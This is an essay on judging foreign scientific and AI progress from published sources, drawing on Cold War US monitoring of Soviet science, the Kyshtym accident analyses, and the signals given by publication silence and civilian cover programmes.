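# Tracking foreign AI progress from open sources, and what Cold War scientific intelligence teaches about it

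## How states follow foreign science from published work

Governments have long tried to judge the state of science in other countries by reading what those countries publish. Many now want to know what a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) developers can do today and what they will be able to do in two years. Espionage might answer part of that, but much of the evidence is public, in research papers, policy texts, procurement notices and downloadable models. Analysts call the study of information that anyone may lawfully obtain open-source intelligence (the term has nothing to do with open-source software). Scientific and technical intelligence is the study of another country's research, technology and weapons development. It uses open sources as well as spies and technical collection, meaning data from instruments such as satellites and radar receivers.

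During the Cold War, the United States followed Soviet science through published work on a large scale, and China built its own system for collecting foreign science. The Soviet case is useful because declassified files and later Soviet and Russian disclosures now supply the ground truth, meaning what later proved to be the case, on many questions. Readers can use it to score old estimates, which are formal judgements, often with dates or numbers, about foreign capabilities that nobody could observe directly. Nobody can yet do this for most current judgements about foreign AI.

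### Describing, forecasting and verifying

A government may use open evidence for different purposes, which need different standards of proof. A description of a foreign programme covers who is working on what, where, and how well. It can rest on the balance of probability, and analysts can correct it using the next batch of papers. A forecast also needs a theory of how people, money and equipment turn into results, and it must include a date and a probability so that people can later check whether it was right. A forecaster with an accurate picture of the present can still fail because the theory was wrong.

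Verification, checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, requires the strongest evidence. The inspecting side has to show that a breach would probably have left visible signs, which a party that breaks the agreement has every reason to remove. A false accusation can also wreck the agreement.

Analysts should weigh a sign by its diagnostic value, which is how much more likely the sign is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks it an even bet that a foreign laboratory has a very large computing cluster. A laboratory with such a cluster would publish a paper on running one with probability 0.6, and a laboratory without one, perhaps working from simulations, would do so with probability 0.2. If the paper appears, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. If no paper appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.4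 to 0.8, and the probability falls only to about 33 per cent. A paper can therefore be fair evidence that something exists even when its absence would be poor evidence against it. A probability of 75 per cent may be enough for a description of the laboratory, but it would be weak grounds for accusing a state of breaking a treaty, as 33 per cent would be for clearing one.

### The American system for Soviet science

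The American system started with captured documents. Army intelligence searched German and Russian ones for traces of Soviet technical work, and a joint Army and Navy centre did the same with Japanese ones. When these documents lost their value, the CIA turned to current Soviet journals. J. J. Bagnall's *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes* describes how the effort grew from there. He wrote it for a classified readership soon after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, partly to correct press coverage he considered misleading.

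To follow foreign science from published work, a state must first obtain the journals. The CIA's early arrangement for this was clumsy, according to *The Foreign Documents Division, 1946-1967* (1974), the agency's internal history of the office that did much of the work. The State Department sent Soviet periodicals to the Library of Congress, which screened them and lent them to the CIA for two weeks at a time. From 1948 the department supplied the CIA directly, and CIA staff briefed the department's procurement officers before they left for their posts.

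The supply of Soviet journals still depended on what the authorities in Moscow chose to release. Bagnall counted 87 available journals in 1952, 165 in 1954 and 328 by April 1956. The number rose because the authorities had begun to release more, not because Soviet science had nearly quadrupled in four years, so the journal count was not a reliable measure of research.

The next step was indexing. The Library of Congress published a monthly index of the titles of all the Russian books and articles it received. It had taken over part of this job from the CIA, which had produced its own bibliography. For a time, the Library had passed that bibliography on to outsiders with the CIA's name removed. The CIA also kept a card file on Soviet scientific institutions. Titles alone were of little use to intelligence analysts, and the CIA's assistant director for operations thought the old bibliography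 had little value for them.

From August 1947 the CIA summarised every Soviet scientific article it received and translated a few in full. This was practical while the journals were few and arrived erratically, but by 1956 it no longer was, and the agencies adopted different methods. The Air Force continued to abstract journals from cover to cover, and by the time Bagnall wrote it was issuing a card for every article in 137 journals. Other agencies had no means of sorting tens of thousands of cards a year and wanted someone to screen the material for them. In April 1956 the CIA therefore began screening all the Soviet scientific periodicals and publishing a digest twice a month. The digest covered research on subjects such as atomic energy, guided missiles and electronics, along with news of scientists and institutes.

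The Soviet abstract journal, *Referativnyi Zhurnal*, summarised Soviet as well as foreign papers, and an American translation office put the Soviet summaries in chemistry, physics and biology into English. Bagnall thought them excellent. American professional societies also abstracted Soviet papers, but usually six to eighteen months after publication.

That translation office was the Joint Publications Research Service. It opened in March 1957, formally as part of the Commerce Department, but Readex's guide to the collection, *Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS) Reports, 1957-1995*, says it acted as a unit within the CIA. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), describes how the service worked. Government analysts and scientists identified texts worth translating, and a small staff sent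 them to chemists, physicists, economists and others who knew a foreign language and translated part-time at home. The service published 38,000 pages in its first sixteen months and 273,449 in fiscal year 1964, by which time science and technology had fallen from about 70 per cent of the output to about 35. The CIA ran a monthly list of translations to keep agencies from paying for the same one twice.

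The Air Force had its own organisation for foreign weapons and technology, known from 1961 as the Foreign Technology Division, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. It translated documents in-house, through contractors and by machine, and kept a database of scientific and technical intelligence. By 1993 the database referred to some 10 million documents, mostly on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, according to *Machine Translation at NAIC* (Bostad, 1995), an account from inside the division's successor.

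All of this was meant to put the right papers before a specialist, who had to work out what they meant. Sometimes that required combining information from several papers. When Bagnall wrote, analysts were testing whether they could piece together a picture of the Soviet guided-missile industry from fragments published in fields with no obvious connection to missiles. According to the CIA history, the State Department commented in 1957 on a survey of the people who used this work, and concluded that many intelligence agencies learned more about the Soviet Union from open publications than from any other source.

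Bagnall estimated that translating all Soviet scientific literature would take 1.5 million pages and more than six million dollars a year, assuming anyone could find enough linguists. His larger objection was that analysts could not have coped with "such an indiscriminate mass of material". The scale supports him. If 35 per cent of the Joint Publications Research Service's pages in 1964 were scientific, it produced about 96,000 scientific pages from all countries, some 6 per cent of Bagnall's figure for the Soviet Union alone. He wanted an alerting and screening mechanism instead, and he thought the agencies had one by then.

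Screening can miss important work in fields that are not already priorities, a drawback Bagnall did not dwell on. Screeners decide what matters from a list of existing priorities, before any specialist has read the full text. A digest built around missiles and atomic energy will include a new result on missiles, but it is much less likely to include an important paper in a field not yet on the list.

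### Whether translation was the bottleneck

Many people in Washington thought language was the real obstacle. One argument preserved in CIA files was that having Soviet scientific literature in English as soon as possible after publication would help national security, and that a machine could do the translating. From 1956, the government funded a machine translation project at Georgetown University. By the mid-1960s, federal agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research, compared with roughly $13 million a year on translation itself. ALPAC, a committee led by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on whether this spending made sense.

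ALPAC defined machine translation as going from source text to useful English with no human translating or editing, and found that nobody had done this for general scientific text or was likely to soon. After eight years of work, the Georgetown group had needed human editors to make its 1962 output usable, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a reading test on physics papers, readers of raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing the output cut the comprehension gap to 13 per cent in physics, but only from 25 to 23 per cent in the earth sciences.

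Nor did the machine save time or money. ALPAC's figures for the main routes in the mid-1960s were these:

| Route | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Technology Division, machine output with human editing | $36 (Russian words) | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent items |
| Foreign Technology Division, outside contractors | $33 (Russian words) | Usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
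| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 (English words) | 50 pages in 15 days, 100 pages in 30 |

The delays came from documents waiting in queues between stages rather than from the computer. Editing the text and reassembling it with its figures and equations accounted for more than 70 per cent of the cost. Experts who compared the products preferred the human translations, which were also cheaper and faster to produce.

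ALPAC then asked whether there was a shortage of translators that machines could relieve. The Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used some 300 of them in an average month. The US Employment Service in Washington had around 500 translators registered and no request for a full-time one. No intelligence organisation that the committee met was asking for more money for human translation. The committee had also heard that the use of translation was "analyst-limited", meaning that nobody would have been free to use more material in English.

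People interested in intelligence quote this part of the report most, and the evidence for it is fairly thin. ALPAC conceded that intelligence needs were harder to judge than civilian ones, and it reported what people had told it but did not measure how analysts spent their time. An agency that doesn't ask for more translation may also not know what it is missing. One Defense Department research body complained in a letter to the committee that routine translation did not go deep enough in its field and that special requests took too long. But it also wrote that many of the articles translated in its area did not deserve the effort, which fits the committee's view that selection and speed mattered more than volume.

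ALPAC also suspected that the government was translating too much. It cited a 1962 study in which referees for American medical journals assessed articles from comparable translated Soviet journals. They would have accepted 76 per cent of the cancer papers, 31 per cent of the physiology papers and 23 per cent of the biophysics papers. That is a reasonable test of what a working scientist should read, but a poor one for an intelligence analyst, because a dull paper can still reveal what equipment an institute has.

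A cheaper remedy was to teach the specialists Russian. ALPAC cited studies in which scientists learned to read papers in their own field in 200 hours or less. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* describes a 1958 televised Russian course in upstate New York that drew more than 10,000 viewers when about 250 were expected. The committee added that even the best translation is useless to someone who cannot follow the subject, which is perhaps a better reason than cost to rely on physicists who have learned some Russian rather than on translators who know some physics.

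The Air Force continued with machine translation and in 1969 installed SYSTRAN, a new system for translating Russian. From 1974 it sent out crude, lightly edited printouts, which cleared an immense backlog. From 1987, by Bostad's account, analysts could run raw machine translation at their own terminals, and they used it mostly on titles, tables of contents, captions and single paragraphs. Machine translation had become useful for screening, because a rough version is enough to decide whether a document deserves a proper translation.

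### From a paper to a judgement about capability

Publication-based inference means drawing conclusions about a programme from what its scientists publish or stop publishing. Getting from a piece of research to a forecast of what a country will build takes seven steps. An authority has to allow publication. The paper has to reach an analyst and get through the screening. The analyst has to understand it and have grounds for believing it, then infer what people and equipment lay behind it. From many such papers the analyst judges the level of the whole field, then what the country can build, and then what it will have built by some date. An analyst who is 90 per cent sure of each step, and treats them as independent, should be only about 48 per cent sure of all seven together.

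Sinkov reviewed the evidence on Soviet science in *Soviet Science and Technology*, which he wrote in 1954–55 as a student at the National War College. The National Security Agency's technical journal printed the paper three years later. One of his main pieces of evidence was a survey of Soviet-bloc geophysics by the Air Technical Intelligence Center, the forerunner of the Foreign Technology Division. The centre reviewed more than 800 publications, some only in abstract, and concluded that Soviet work in the selected fields was comparable to American work and more significant than many Americans realised.

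Those 800 publications had all passed Soviet censorship. Sinkov noted that officials checked every item before release and that their standards of secrecy were much stricter than American ones. Censorship is also selective. In the early years, Bagnall's colleagues found a surprising amount about research in progress but "virtually nothing on its technical application", which was what military readers most wanted. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect on AI companies, which may publish a general method but withhold the details that make it work at scale.

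Papers that pass the censor can still be hard for foreigners to obtain or read. The Soviet Union printed some in small editions that were hard to get abroad, and it stopped adding English and French abstracts to most of its journals. Sinkov, using CIA figures, reported that 86 periodicals were obtained for study between 1950 and 1954, with gaps in some of the runs. Bagnall counted 165 available in 1954. The two men may have been counting different things, but a reader who saw only Sinkov's figure would have thought the collection much less complete than a reader who saw only Bagnall's.

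Sinkov thought the research journals that did arrive gave valid evidence of how many researchers a field had, how good they were, how hard their problems were, and what any special facilities they needed were like. The evidence about facilities is the strongest, since an experiment that needs a particular instrument is hard to report convincingly without one. Official statistics were less reliable because they gave percentages instead of absolute numbers and sometimes presented planned output as actual output.

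Judging a whole field from its papers is less reliable than judging a single paper. In their survey, the Air Force analysts based their verdict on the number of facilities and researchers, the "apparent technical level" of the problems and the "apparent quality" of the people. The word "apparent" was appropriate because the analysts had not visited the laboratories and did not control how their sample was selected.

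The survey did not trace the step from research to working technology, which governments care about most. It called the importance of some of the Soviet work for air operations "not directly evident". Sinkov found the same divide across his material. The literature gave a clear picture of pure science, while the evidence on technology was plentiful and contradictory. Readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other, as the case of automation shows. An Air Force study inferred from the extent of the Soviet literature that Russian design of mechanisms had a better theoretical basis than British or American practice. Sinkov set beside it a Soviet paper that foresaw the use of automatic computing in industry, but neither document showed that any Soviet factory was using it.

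For technology he relied on hardware, especially equipment captured in Korea, which engineers could take apart to see how well it worked and how easily a factory could produce it. Censorship did not affect a captured radio transmitter, and the transmitter showed what had actually been manufactured, which published theory could not. But the samples were few, and some were years old.

The last link, from the present to the future, depends least on the papers. Sinkov observed that the Soviet Union was producing almost twice as many science graduates a year as the United States. He reasoned that if the same proportion reached the top level, the country must be producing about twice as many first-rate scientists. He had evidence for the graduate numbers, but the equal proportion was an assumption, which he supported with what he knew of Soviet curricula and published research. His conclusion could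 be no more reliable than that assumption. Even if it was right, it did not show what the state would have those scientists work on or how soon their work would produce results.

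## Two laboratories' readings of Soviet papers on the Kyshtym accident

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, a town in the southern Urals. The Soviet government did not admit it until June 1989. Before then, researchers at two American national laboratories tried to work out what had happened. At Oak Ridge, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, in *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), drew on more than 150 Soviet scientific papers and concluded that an accident had probably released nuclear waste. At Los Alamos, Soran and Stillman, in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982), instead blamed years of careless operation. They knew the Oak Ridge findings but cited few of the Soviet papers, relying mostly on informants, maps and a biography of the physicist Igor Kurchatov. The two laboratories disagreed partly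 because they weighed different evidence.

### Medvedev's inference from deer, pike and lakes

Both studies responded to Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist in exile in London. In November 1976 he wrote in *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had erupted in the Urals in 1958 and killed hundreds of people. Sir John Hill of the UK Atomic Energy Authority dismissed this as science fiction. Medvedev replied in June 1977 with evidence from Soviet radioecology, the study of how radioactive substances move through soil, water and living things. He reasoned that if a large part of the Urals had become radioactive, Soviet biologists would have done research there and published the results.

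The biologists listed the trees, animals and soils at their sites but did not explain how the sites had become radioactive, and almost none of them named the region. Some wrote only of an area that had received a "single treatment". Medvedev compared the lists with the known ranges of the species and concluded that the sites lay between the cities of Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk. One paper named Chelyabinsk province as the source of its animals. The new location corrected his first account, which had put the accident near Blagoveshchensk, more than 300 kilometres to the west.

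Medvedev estimated the size of the sites from the animals and the lakes. One team had collected 21 deer from contaminated land, and he judged from the space such a herd needs that the site covered at least 260 square kilometres. Two of the lakes covered 4.5 and 11.3 square kilometres, and biologists had taken more than a quarter of a tonne of pike from another in seven months. Nobody would deliberately contaminate areas of this size for an experiment.

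Medvedev's calculation of the amount of radioactive material was much less accurate. He calculated that the land draining into one lake held a billion curies of strontium-90, a long-lived product of nuclear fission (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second). That was more than the waste tanks held at Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State, after more than two decades of military production. He had assumed that no water flowed out of the lake, but the Soviet data showed that it did.

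### How Oak Ridge tested the idea

The Oak Ridge ecologists repeated the search and tried to separate what Medvedev had shown from what he had guessed. Stanley Auerbach presented the results to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 1979. The commission's transcript, *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), also reprints the group's first article.

The analysts first considered whether the contamination could have been deliberate. The Soviet papers reported up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre, thousands of times the level from weapons fallout and close to the level that harms organisms. But many of the studies measured how strontium moves through an ecosystem, and a researcher studying that would avoid toxic doses because sick animals distort the results. On one 100-metre plot, the contamination was also spread almost at random, which a careful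 experimenter would have avoided.

They learned more about the source from the isotopes. Ordinary fission waste contains about equal activities of strontium-90 and caesium-137, and the two decay at nearly the same rate, so the ratio stays near one for years. At the Soviet land sites, strontium exceeded caesium by more than a hundred to one. A bomb or a burning reactor would have spread both, so something must have removed the caesium first. Auerbach suggested that heating the waste above 400°C could have driven the caesium off, or that Soviet chemists could have extracted it to make radiation sources for sterilising food.

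Cerium-144 decays much faster than strontium-90, so the ratio of cerium to strontium can be used to date nuclear waste. Oak Ridge put the ratio at 14 to 1 in waste 350 days old, 9.6 to 1 at 500 days and 5.7 to 1 at 700. One Soviet study of lakes started from a ratio of about 10 to 1. Oak Ridge concluded that the waste had been one to two years old when it escaped, which fit a plant reprocessing recent fuel rather than Medvedev's long-buried dump.

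In the 1979 article, the group committed only to a minimum of 25 square kilometres of heavy contamination, because the site might have been ten times smaller than Medvedev thought if the biologists had removed the entire deer herd and not just a sample. The group could not completely rule out a chronic release into the river system, although that explanation conflicted with some of the eyewitness evidence. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet biophysicist who later emigrated to Israel, had driven through the area around 1960 and seen a long stretch of empty land, with chimneys where houses had stood and signs telling drivers not to stop. The group listed five possible types of accident, including the detonation of nitrate wastes in a storage tank, but did not choose between them. It also wrote that nobody could yet prove that an accident had happened.

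A year later, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach were more confident. In *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (*Science*, 1980), they considered the contaminated zone confirmed, mainly by the Soviet literature. They estimated that it held between 100,000 and 1,000,000 curies of strontium-90, and that the authorities had resettled the people living in an area of 100 to 1,000 square kilometres.

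### What the CIA had heard, and why officials doubted it

The CIA had been receiving informants' reports about the accident since 1958. It released a set of them to a citizens' group in November 1977, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reproduces them. Soviet visitors to the Brussels fair in 1958 said that people throughout the Soviet Union knew of an atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring. A report of March 1959 described an accident in the winter of 1957 at a plant in Kasli, near Kyshtym, after which shops in a nearby city closed and the authorities brought in fresh food by train and truck. Another informant described burned villages and an explosion in March 1958 that he could not identify as nuclear or chemical. He had also heard that the Techa, the river that drains the area around the plant, was highly radioactive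 by 1954.

So the CIA had the place and the resettlement roughly right, but it had several conflicting dates and no clear cause. In December 1976 its imagery analysts were asked to look for a nuclear waste dump near Blagoveshchensk, the wrong location given in Medvedev's first account, and found none. Auerbach told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that he had used the released CIA reports and that no classified information had modified his account, so the Oak Ridge reading did not depend on classified confirmation.

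American officials accepted that there had been some nuclear accident but doubted that waste could explode. In January 1978 Dale Myers, an under secretary at the Energy Department, wrote to Congress that he assumed Soviet waste practice in the 1950s had been generally similar to America's, and that the department's safety studies had identified no credible accident caused by exploding waste. This is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign programme has the aims, methods or constraints of one's own. Outside experts were sceptical too. W. Stratton and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 1979 that a steam explosion in a waste tank was "most improbable" (quoted in Understanding Society, *Soviet nuclear disasters*, 2019).

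### The Los Alamos argument, step by step

The Energy Department then asked Los Alamos for an analysis. Soran and Stillman openly stated their main assumption, which was that the Kyshtym plant resembled Hanford. By 1947, when construction started in the Urals, Hanford's technology was well established, and a 1945 American government report had outlined the bomb project. Informants also described the Soviet separation plant, where chemists extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, and it sounded very similar to the American ones.

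The assumption helped Soran and Stillman analyze the reactors. Hanford took cooling water from the Columbia River and returned it after a few hours. If Kyshtym did the same with the Techa, the effects would have been far worse, because the Techa carries about 95 to 130 cubic feet of water a second and the Columbia an average of 121,000. Leaking fuel would have contaminated the Techa and the villages along it for years. Soran and Stillman argued that the authorities must eventually have moved the villagers out and burned their houses.

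They attributed the dead vegetation to gases from the separation plant's chimney. Nitrogen oxides would have turned to nitric acid in the damp air. One informant reported that grass and trees had died for 15 to 20 kilometres around. The gases might also have carried radioactive iodine.

Soran and Stillman dropped the comparison with Hanford when they came to the waste itself. Hanford kept its most dangerous liquid waste in underground steel tanks, but they proposed that the Soviet plant had poured its waste into a dry lake bed, and that wind could later have scattered the contaminated clay. They also considered a chemical explosion of ammonium nitrate and solvent in the dried pond. They presented two explanations, a nuclear catastrophe that killed hundreds or a series of minor incidents made worse by sloppy practice, and chose the second.

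The argument fails because a polluted river does not rule out a waste accident. A badly run plutonium plant would pollute the Techa whether or not one of its tanks later exploded, so the pollution is little evidence either way. The same is true of the evacuations. Soran and Stillman correctly wrote that they could explain these "without even opening the possibility of a nuclear disaster", but being able to explain them without an accident does not make an accident unlikely.

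They also did not explain the isotopes. Acid rain does not deposit strontium, and iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, would have decayed away long before the biologists arrived. Their waste pond does not account for the isotopes either. They described caesium and strontium salts both collecting at its deepest point, so wind or an explosion should have spread the two together, but the Soviet biologists had found strontium with hardly any caesium.

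Soran and Stillman were also selective with their informants. Soldiers who had trained on contaminated ground near Chelyabinsk said their instructors blamed a reactor explosion in 1956. Soran and Stillman took this as evidence that the plant was the source of the contamination but ignored the reported explosion. They suggested that stories of a volcano-like blast might come from the excavation of a reactor pit. One of the main stories they relied on described red dust that stripped the trees south of Chelyabinsk. Oak Ridge had been warier of this story because its dates were inconsistent and the place was about 130 kilometres from Kasli.

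Scientists objected at the time to the idea that acid rain and soil composition had devastated the area. *Russian Kyshtym incident*, a 1982 article from Vanderbilt University in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, rejected this explanation.

### How the estimates compare with the record

The Soviet news agency Tass acknowledged the explosion in June 1989, in a report on a local debate about a new nuclear power station. Soviet specialists then prepared an official account, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published as *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals*. According to the summary of this account in ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, the cooling system failed, a tank of high-level waste exploded chemically, and radioactive material spread over a strip 8 to 9 kilometres wide and 105 kilometres long. Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2017) put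 the total release at 20 million curies, of which 2 million went beyond the plant. Johnston's *Database of radiological incidents and related events* (2004) gives about 54,000 curies of strontium-90 deposited.

| | Medvedev | Oak Ridge | Los Alamos | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1957–58 | Winter of 1957–58 | No single event; pollution from the late 1940s | 29 September 1957 |
| Cause | Eruption of buried waste | Probably an accident at a separation plant or waste store | Cooling water, chimney gases and perhaps an open waste pond | Chemical explosion in a waste tank |
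| Area | More than 2,600 km² contaminated | At least 25 km² heavily contaminated (1979); 100–1,000 km² resettled (1980) | No total; about 40 km² for a military training range | About 1,060 km² withdrawn from farming |
| Strontium-90 | 1 billion curies (37,000 PBq) around one lake | 100,000–1,000,000 curies (3.7–37 PBq) | No estimate | About 54,000 curies (2 PBq) |

(A petabecquerel, PBq, is a million billion decays a second.)

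Oak Ridge estimated only strontium-90, whereas the 2 million curies given in 1989 press reports covered every radioactive substance that left the plant, so comparing the two makes Oak Ridge's estimate look too low. Compared with the 54,000 curies of strontium-90 that left the plant, Oak Ridge's range is too high by a factor of between 2 and 19. If the waste that fell inside the plant had the same composition, the whole release contained about 540,000 curies of strontium-90, which is well within the range. The smaller figure is probably the fairer test, because the biologists had been working in forests and lakes outside the plant.

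One possible reason for the overestimate appears in the 1979 briefing. Auerbach estimated that a single lake held between 100,000 and 1,000,000 curies, but he warned that poor practice might have put waste into it over many years. If so, a reader who attributed all of the lake's radioactivity to the accident would have counted that waste as well.

Estimates of the contaminated area depend on the level of contamination used to define it. Oak Ridge's minimum of 25 square kilometres referred to land with about 1 millicurie of strontium-90 per square metre, or 1,000 curies per square kilometre. A total of 54,000 curies spread evenly over the 1,060 square kilometres of withdrawn farmland would average about 51 curies per square kilometre. The two areas are therefore a small, very radioactive core and a much larger area that was unsafe to farm. Later accounts also differ. *The Kyshtym Explosion*,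 from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes a trace four miles by thirty, about a third of the area of the strip in the official report.

Oak Ridge was most accurate about the cause, mainly because of the isotope evidence. It had included a waste-tank explosion in its list of possible accidents. Strontium-90 made up less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity that left the plant, which fits Oak Ridge's conclusion that the waste was young and that most of its radioactivity came from shorter-lived substances. Oak Ridge dated the accident no more accurately than the CIA's informants did, because papers published years later, with no history of the site, are a poor guide to when an accident happened.

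Los Alamos was right about more than its conclusion suggests. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, waste released into the Techa caused serious contamination that led the authorities to evacuate around 20 villages and several thousand people. The plant also discharged huge amounts of waste into an open lake, much as Soran and Stillman had supposed. Their Hanford assumption might have led them to the right answer if they had kept to it, because the waste that exploded was in a tank.

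Medvedev's claim of hundreds of deaths remains unsupported. Tass said that nobody had been hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, and Johnston lists no confirmed casualties. The Oak Ridge papers could not have shown how many people died, because they were about plants, fish and deer. Auerbach told the commissioners that his group had not searched the Soviet medical literature, which he thought needed readers with medical training.

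## What silence and cover stories hide from readers

The biologists who worked near Kyshtym left out the cause of the contamination, but they published measurements from which researchers at Oak Ridge could infer it. Analysts have much less evidence when a whole line of papers stops. They also struggle when a secret programme works in the same field as civilian science and its members publish only the harmless part of their work.

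### Flerov and the missing fission papers

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, without a neutron striking them. After the German invasion Flerov trained as an air force engineer, but he kept pressing his colleagues to resume nuclear research. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, and he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union needed its own programme, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

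The papers had stopped because American physicists had agreed among themselves to withhold them. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces how this happened. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to organise a ban on publication in early 1939, but a French team published anyway and the plan collapsed. Once war broke out that September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld work on fission and anything else of military interest. Physicists in the neutral United States kept publishing until June 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on the subject.

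The physicists hid the details very well, but they could not hide that they had stopped publishing. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. German scientists measured the same property later in 1940, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

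That silence began well before there was a full bomb project to protect. The government took no part in Breit's scheme, and its own uranium committee was doing almost nothing. President Roosevelt approved exploring a bomb only in October 1941, according to *David Holloway's Interview* from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Anyone who drew Flerov's conclusion in the autumn of 1940 would have been about a year early.

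The same reasoning would have failed if applied to the Soviet Union. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists had left for war work. An American who noticed the gap in publications in early 1942 could easily have taken it as a sign of a Soviet bomb project, which did not yet exist.

A more specific sign for Soviet physicists was that no American responded to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery, although it was important enough that other laboratories should have repeated or disputed it. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant, called this one of the foundations of the Soviet belief in an American bomb. JF Ptak Science Books quotes his remark from a book by the physicist Herbert York. War work is an unlikely explanation for the silence, because the discovery came out while the United States was still at peace.

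Flerov's letter may have had no effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes it as unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. By then Moscow had a British report, received in October 1941 from a Soviet agent in London, which said that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium and two to three years of work. Nobody acted on it at the time. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. Flerov had inferred from the missing papers that the Americans were probably working on something, but only the stolen report gave an amount of uranium and a schedule.

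### Putting numbers on silence

The strength of an inference like Flerov's depends on how often scientists stop publishing for reasons other than secrecy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 research groups, or 2 per cent, belong to a secret project, and that 80 per cent of the secret groups and 10 per cent of the ordinary ones stop publishing. That makes 16 silent secret groups and 98 silent ordinary ones, so a silent group has a 16 in 114 chance of being secret, or about 14 per cent. This is seven times the original 2 per cent, but the group is still probably ordinary.

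If commercial secrecy silences 60 per cent of the ordinary groups, 588 of them are silent. The probability for any one silent group is then only about 2.6 per cent, barely above the analyst's starting estimate. The table gives two more cases.

| Case | Silent secret groups (of 20) | Silent ordinary groups (of 980) | Chance that a silent group is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary groups seldom fall silent | 16 (80%) | 98 (10%) | 14% |
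| Commercial secrecy is common | 16 (80%) | 588 (60%) | 2.6% |
| Secret groups keep publishing as cover | 1 (5%) | 98 (10%) | 1% |
| Analyst counts only groups that drop one subject and continue with others | 10 (50%) | 49 (5%) | 17% |

When secret groups keep publishing harmless work, their silence on sensitive subjects is weak evidence that they aren't working on them. A more useful sign for an analyst is a company that abruptly stops publishing on one subject but continues on related ones, because fewer companies do this than keep quiet about nearly everything.

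The starting probability matters just as much. If other evidence, such as procurement notices, already puts the chance of a secret project at 20 per cent, silence raises it to 67 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second.

Real analysts do not know these rates and have to estimate them from the habits of the country and the field. *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* describes how the Soviet authorities imposed secrecy on all kinds of research from 1947. After that, a gap in one institute's publications meant very little. Groups also stop publishing because an idea failed or the lead researcher changed jobs. Some papers that seem to be missing are in Chinese databases that foreigners cannot open.

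### Biopreparat and the use of civilian science as cover

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons. Soon afterwards the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and other medical products. It did some civilian work, but its institutes, which employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, also developed plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases as weapons.

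Soviet papers on plague and anthrax were no guide to the biological weapons programme, because a country where both diseases occur naturally needs to study them. American translators followed this open research. Readex's *Risk and Reward* (2017) describes a 1962 Soviet volume, nominally from the Ministry of Health, that deals mostly with the epidemiology of plague and also touches on anthrax, cholera and brucellosis. The work could have been used to make biological weapons or to defend against them. A health ministry with no interest in weapons would have published much the same volume, so it was almost no help in judging whether a weapons programme existed.

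Technical collection did not fill the gap. Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, calls the Soviet nuclear programme a nearly ideal target for technical intelligence because so many of its activities were observable from a distance. Chemical and biological weapons were extraordinarily difficult targets, mainly because of the kind of access collectors needed. A fermenter used for vaccines looks much like one used for anthrax, and satellite images cannot show what is growing inside.

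Western governments had long suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they learned its scale mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992. Defectors can be unreliable sources, and specialists still dispute some of Alibek's claims. But British and American inspectors who visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 saw facilities for testing aerosols that they did not think civilian work could explain.

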